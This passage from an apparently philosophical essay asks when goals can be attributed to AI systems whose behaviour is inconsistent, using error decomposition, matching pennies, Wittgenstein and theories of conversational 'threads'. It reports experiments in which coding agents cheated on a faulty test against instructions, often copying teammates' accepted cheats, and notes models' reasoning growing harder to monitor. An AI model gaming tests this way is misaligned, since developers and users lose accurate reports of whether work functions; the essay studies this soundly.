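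The evidence does not yet support saying that the models have the goal of bringing about the outcomes they rank highly. A ranking doesn't imply such a goal even in people, since someone can sincerely prefer one team to win a match they are only watching on television. When the models were told that writing well could help bring about an outcome, they wrote no better for a preferred outcome than for one near the bottom of their ranking, which counts against their having the goal.

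This conclusion covers only the models and outcomes in these experiments, and developers have since released more capable systems. It also does not rule out other goals, such as completing the task in the prompt. The changes across contexts raise the question of what to say when there is no stable ranking.

In a stronger test, researchers would give an agent tools, an ordinary task, and an opportunity they don't mention to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. They would then block the easiest route to that outcome, see whether the agent finds another, and compare it with an agent of similar ability that ranks the outcome low. If only the first agent kept finding ways to bring the outcome about, even though this made it do somewhat worse on its assigned task, it would be reasonable to say that it wants what it says it prefers.

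## Whether a system without a stable pattern can have a goal

Suppose a user gives a coding agent a hundred broken programs, and it gets only half of them working. This could happen for at least four reasons, and what we should say about the agent's goal depends on the reason.

| Kind of instability | What the agent does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one goal | Always tries to repair the code but often fails | Repeating a case gives different results, and the failures look like attempts at a repair |
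| Goals that vary with context | Repairs code when alone, but deletes tests when other agents do | Results are steady within each context and differ between them |
| Goals that change over time | Repaired the first fifty programs, then began deleting tests | The same case gives a different result later on |
| No pattern at any level | Repairs, deletes or does something unrelated | Nothing about the case, the context or the time helps to predict the result |

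If an agent's behaviour is inconsistent only because of random errors, we can attribute the goal and report how often the agent fails. If its goal varies with context, we have to name the context, as in "it wants working code when it works alone". If its goal changes over time, we have to say when it had the goal. If its behaviour has no pattern at all, it is unclear whether we can attribute any goal.

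### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

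Consider two agents whose code has to pass ten tests. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always passes the same five tests and fails the others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues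 conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent rather than the result of pursuing a stable goal.

Models are hard to compare by this measure because it can give a more reliable agent a higher incoherence score. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. An agent that passes 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95, while one that passes 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6. The comparison between longer and shorter attempts avoids this problem because their success rates were similar.

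The measure can also count an effect of context as noise. For the exam questions, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs. If a model reliably gave one answer after some examples and another answer after others, the difference would count as variance.

### The same model, alone and in a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how large the effect of context can be. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

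When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code and labelled it as accepted or rejected. Among the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat.

Suppose half of the agents see each kind of record. Overall, 49 per cent of them cheat, which looks like coin flipping and has a variance of 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25. But 4 per cent cheat in the first group and 94 per cent in the second, so the variance within the groups is only 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.04 and 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.06. The difference between the groups therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the overall variance, and an observer who reads the record can predict nearly every choice.

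An agent that cheats in one situation and not in the other might still have a single goal, just as Romeo walks straight ahead to reach Juliet on one day and climbs a wall on another. The goal might be to get its work accepted. Consistent with this, adding a sentence that said the team accepts code that passes the tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even when the record was empty. But if agents had this goal, those that saw their teammates' honest work rejected should have cheated too, and very few did.

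Vaid thinks the accepted label acts as permission. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents a method that works. We could predict these results fairly well by saying that an agent does what its team permits and sometimes copies what works, but that describes two tendencies more than a goal.

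A single goal may explain why a system behaves differently in different contexts, so it is worth looking for one before attributing two. But we must be able to predict from that goal what the system will do in each context. We can't do this with "It wants to do whatever the context suggests", because that fits any behaviour.

Claude Opus 5.5 was more stable. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains a model to be honest, and sees it behave honestly in situations like those in training, may therefore have produced a much narrower disposition than "it wants to be honest" suggests.

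Some training carries over to very different situations. Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about its constitution, which describes how the model should behave, improved its behaviour on tests that did not resemble those documents. Training it on stories about AI systems acting admirably also helped. Teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others often worked better than showing it examples of good behaviour. So context-dependence isn't a fixed feature of language models, and researchers have to find out how far each disposition extends.

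### Matching pennies

The simplest answer to the fourth kind of instability is that a system without a pattern has no goal. An interpretationist would agree, because no interpretation explains such a system's behaviour. Wittgenstein's examples of the speakers who make irregular sounds and the man with the compasses similarly suggest that behaviour without a pattern doesn't follow a rule.

A system can have a goal even if its actions show no pattern. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a point if the sides are the same and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time. A skilled opponent will notice and always show tails, so the matcher will lose an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round. The opponent can also exploit any other bias or habit, such as alternating between heads and tails, so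 the matcher's best strategy is to flip a fair coin each time.

A player may be trying as hard as she can to win even though her choices have no pattern. In matching pennies, for example, the best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random, so a record of a perfect player's choices would be as impossible to compress as Dennett's picture F. If her opponent also plays perfectly, she wins half the time whatever she does, so the goal of winning predicts her choices no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore gives her a score of 0, the same as a mouse that moves at random.

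To distinguish her from someone who is idly flipping a coin, an experimenter can change the game:

| Change | Player who wants to win | Idle coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent shows heads 70% of the time | Learns to show heads and wins about 70% | Wins half |
| The opponent switches to tails 70% of the time | Switches to tails | Wins half |
| The player sees the opponent's coin first | Always matches it | Wins half |
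| Matching on heads wins 3 points, against a skilled opponent | Shows heads a third of the time | Shows heads half the time |

In the first of these games, a player who shows heads in 90 per cent of rounds scores 0.37 per round on the measure. At that rate, about 13 rounds are enough to favour the goal over guessing by 100 to 1. The second game rules out the explanation that the player merely likes heads.

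In the last game, a higher prize for heads makes a good player show heads less often. If she shows heads with probability p, she gains an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 when her opponent shows heads, and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p when he shows tails. He will choose whichever is worse for her, so she does best when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. Someone who was only attracted to the bigger prize would show heads more often, so showing heads less often is good evidence that she understands the game and wants to win it.

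The view that a system can't have a goal without a pattern is still defensible if the pattern can lie in what the system *would* do. But then nobody can prove that a system has no goal, since it might reveal one in a situation nobody has tried. This seems acceptable as long as anyone who attributes a goal to an erratic system has to name a situation in which the goal would change what the system does. If a player still wins only half the time after seeing her opponent's coin, and nothing prevents her from matching it, there is very little reason to think she wants to win.

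### A country that lasts two minutes

Some systems may not exist long enough to show a pattern. In part VI of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates a country in a wilderness. The country lasts two minutes and is an exact copy of part of England, including everything that people there are doing. One of its inhabitants does just what an English mathematician does when doing a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether we ought to say that this man is calculating. He suggests that we could imagine a past and a future for those two minutes that would make us call what the man is doing something quite different.

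The man would write 125 if someone asked him for 68 + 57, and he might correct a slip. But nobody taught him to add, and he never attended the school he remembers. If following a rule requires an established custom, he isn't following the rule for addition. On Millikan's account he has no purposes either, since neither evolution nor learning shaped him.

Goals in the behavioural sense are easier to attribute to him. If he is walking to a door and the god puts a chair in his way, he will go round it. His short life limits what an observer can find out, but it doesn't change what he would do if someone moved the door. A goal can therefore last just two minutes if goals depend on dispositions, but not if they depend on history.

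A conversation with a language model may also last two minutes, but it has more background. The model learned from a record of real customs, and the people who use its answers take part in those customs. An experimenter can restart the same conversation as often as necessary, so its shortness matters much less than it would for a creature that lived only once.

Wittgenstein's point about imagining a different past applies to such conversations. Suppose a model writes, "I will delete the tests now." If an earlier message asked for a scene in a play about a rogue programmer, the sentence is a line of dialogue. If the model has access to the files and the user has asked it to tidy them up, the model is saying what it is about to do. An observer who reads only the last two minutes of a long session can't tell which.

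### Looking for a smaller unit

A model may show no single pattern across all its conversations but a clear one within each. This would be a reason to change the *unit of attribution*, the thing we say has the goal.

Chalmers considers several candidates for what a user is talking to, and Congdon goes through each one. The model is a poor candidate because it does nothing until a computer runs it. So is a particular piece of hardware, because each machine handles many conversations and can pass any of them to another machine. A third candidate is a running copy of the model that moves between machines, but a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user is talking to. Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of running instances in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. The philosopher Simon Goldstein also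 counts one agent per conversation.

Chalmers considers the objection that language models behave too erratically to be interpreted as believing or wanting things. He accepts that they may be too inconsistent in some areas to have even quasi-beliefs or quasi-desires, but he thinks a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to work elsewhere, and that current models seem to have one. This is a good reply to the claim that a few contradictions show a model has no desires, since people contradict themselves too. But it doesn't establish where the core ends. Models that ranked outcomes consistently in surveys did not write better to obtain the ones they ranked highly, so it would have been wrong to assume that the core covered both their survey answers and their writing effort.

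Vaid's experiments give some evidence about which unit a goal should be attributed to. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The weights were the same in both cases, so the tendency mostly stayed with the conversation. The notes don't contain the full history that Chalmers's threads require, so his view puts the boundary between units in about the right place here.

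The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a thread is more than a record. In an argument discussed in *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might handle successive steps of one conversation. He compares this to a medical practice where a patient sees a different doctor each time, and the doctors don't become one person by passing on detailed transcripts.

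Keeling and Street answer that the doctors differ from one another, while two running copies of a model are functional duplicates, with the same dispositions given the same transcript. This answer works less well when a company sends some messages to a larger model and others to a smaller one. They therefore also argue that the user and the model create the character together, and that it isn't inside any copy of the model. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons might similarly create a Ruthless Queen and a bard who annoys her. Anyone who knows the Queen can predict that she will snap at the bard when he speaks out of turn, but trying to derive this from the players' brains would be hopeless. Keeling and Street conclude that such characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense, with beliefs and desires of their own.

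If a chatbot seems to long for freedom only while one particular user keeps asking about it, the apparent goal may come mostly from that user. An experimenter could test this by having someone else take over the conversation halfway through. If the chatbot keeps returning to its freedom when the new user wants help with a recipe, the goal more plausibly belongs to the character the chatbot is playing.

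Murray Shanahan and his colleagues use role-play to describe how characters arise, but they doubt that there is always one definite character. On their view, a model maintains many possible characters at once, and fewer remain as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object before the first question, but a chatbot may answer every question consistently without having settled on one. If the user asks for its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

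A goal, too, may not be settled at a given point in a conversation. Suppose a researcher takes a conversation at one point and continues it a hundred times. If the model pursues the same outcome in 95 of the continuations, it makes sense to say that the conversation already had that goal. If it pursues one outcome in half of them and a different one in the other half, the goal was not settled at that point, even though each continuation might look single-minded when read alone. Behaviour described as role-play can still cause harm, as Shanahan and his colleagues recognise. For example, an agent that plays a character who deletes files really does delete them.

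### Whether a smaller unit can rescue any attribution

If a smaller unit is acceptable whenever a larger one shows no pattern, it is hard to see how an attribution could ever fail. A model that contradicts itself between conversations would have a different goal in each, and one that contradicts itself within a conversation would have a different goal in each message. Congdon points out that a program could alternate between two models from one token to the next and probably still produce coherent text, and he proposes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. He also objects that a single prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than like states of mind.

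Dennett's compression test gives a way to limit how small the unit can be. Suppose an agent makes a series of two-way choices, and within each conversation 95 per cent of them serve a single goal. Listing one choice takes 1 bit without the goal and about 0.29 bits with it, so the goal saves 0.71 bits per choice. But the observer also has to state which goal each conversation has:

| Possible goals | Bits to state the goal | Choices needed before it saves anything |
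|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | About 10 | 14 |
| One for every possible series of choices | As many as there are choices | It never does |

Using a goal to explain a single choice or a single token therefore doesn't shorten the description of the behaviour. The wider the range of goals an observer considers, the longer each unit of behaviour has to be before a goal does shorten it.

This calculation changes if something outside the conversation, such as the prompt or the team's record, reveals the goal, because the observer then needs no bits to state it. Short conversations can then contribute to a real pattern, but the pattern belongs to the model across its contexts. In the case of Congdon's villain, if the prompt reliably turns a helpful model into a villain, we can predict the change, and we have learned something about how the model responds to prompts. That may be a better description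 than saying a new agent appeared with new desires.

The same limit applies to goals that change over time. Orseau and colleagues' triangle, which headed for one balloon and then another, looked like an agent only when they allowed for a change of goal. Allowing one change in a long journey adds little to the explanation, but allowing a change at every step would make the explanation fit any behaviour.

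### Goals that are partly present

Another response is to stop requiring a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of things that a believer would typically do, think and feel, and that people can match it partly. *In-Between Believing* (2001) discusses someone who gradually forgets the surname of a man he knew at college. For a time he can't recall the name but would still recognise it. Schwitzgebel thinks there need be no correct answer to whether he believes that this was the man's name. In a later example, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to her students suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel says that she neither quite believes it nor quite fails to. On his account, once we have described what she is disposed to do in each kind of situation,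 there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

Schwitzgebel's account suits a model that follows a rule against cheating when it works alone but breaks it after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If someone asks whether the model wants to follow the rule, "partly" is more accurate than "yes" or "no". Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include feelings, such as a believer's surprise when the belief turns out to be false, and it is unclear what would count as such feelings in an AI system. But someone could use only the behavioural part of his account.

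The trouble is that "partly" covers very different cases. Here are three agents that each repair the code half the time:

| Agent | Repairs when alone | Repairs after seeing a deletion accepted | Repairs overall, if the two are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries in every case but often fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows its team | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Repairs or deletes at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

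Only the second agent becomes predictable once we know the context. The first and third have identical success rates, but more time should help only the first. It would be odd to say that the third agent partly wants working code, just as it would be odd to say that a coin partly wants to land heads. Even if goals come in degrees, a system needs some minimum amount of direction to have a goal at all.

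Schwitzgebel could accept all this, since he advises describing the dispositions. Developers have to decide whether to let the agent edit the tests, and a description helps them do this better than a verdict would. If the agent deletes tests only after seeing another agent do so, they can let it edit them when it works alone. They couldn't learn this from a single figure of 50 per cent.

### Goals that a system carries out badly

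A novice archer's arrows may land all over a field although she aims at the same target every time. Similarly, an AI system might represent one goal throughout while its actions vary because it lacks the skill to achieve that goal. This view has some appeal for anyone who, like Goldstein and Levinstein, looks for both internal representations and dispositions to act, since a system could meet the first condition much better than the second.

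Hägele and colleagues built a toy version of this case. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an *optimiser*, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network received its current position as a string of digits and had to write out the next step. The researchers then let it continue from its own predictions, so that its errors could build up. As the networks got larger, the bias shrank much faster than the variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out a long series of steps towards it. This is plausible, but the experiment measured where the networks ended up, which doesn't show that anything inside them represented the lowest point.

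Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that "it wants this but is bad at getting it" can fit any behaviour, so the claim needs separate evidence. For the archer, that evidence is the average position of her arrows. If each arrow misses by about a metre in a random direction, the average of 25 is typically off by only about 20 centimetres, so we can tell what she is aiming at from fairly few arrows.

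Suppose an archer's arrows centre on a point a metre to the left of the target. Hägele and colleagues would call this bias, which they associate with consistently pursuing the wrong objective. But she might be aiming at the target with a crooked sight. To find out, we can move the target five metres to the right. If the centre of her shots moves by the same amount, she is aiming at the target and making the same error each time. If her arrows keep landing where they did before, she isn't aiming at the target. So the test of whether a system has the goal we expected is whether its behaviour follows the goal when somebody moves it. Neither random nor systematic errors settle the question.

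An experimenter can test whether an erratic coding agent has a goal by changing what counts as working code. If its failed attempts now come close to meeting the new specification instead of the old one, the agent was trying to meet whatever specification it was given. Such an agent should also succeed more often when the task is easier or when it can try again. If an agent fails because it isn't trying to meet the specification, there is no reason to expect it to improve in either case.

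A goal has to affect a system's behaviour somewhere, even if the system rarely achieves it. A representation of working code inside the agent would not be enough to attribute a goal if that representation made no difference to what the agent does.

A language model's written reasoning sometimes shows which kind of failure has occurred, for example when the model describes a sensible repair and then makes a typing error. This evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He says investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decision.

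Researchers may therefore have to compare a model's activations in successful and failed runs. If they find the same target in both, and changing it changes what the model attempts, then the model had the same goal when it failed as when it succeeded. If the target differs from run to run, the model was pursuing different goals, even if it received the same prompt every time.
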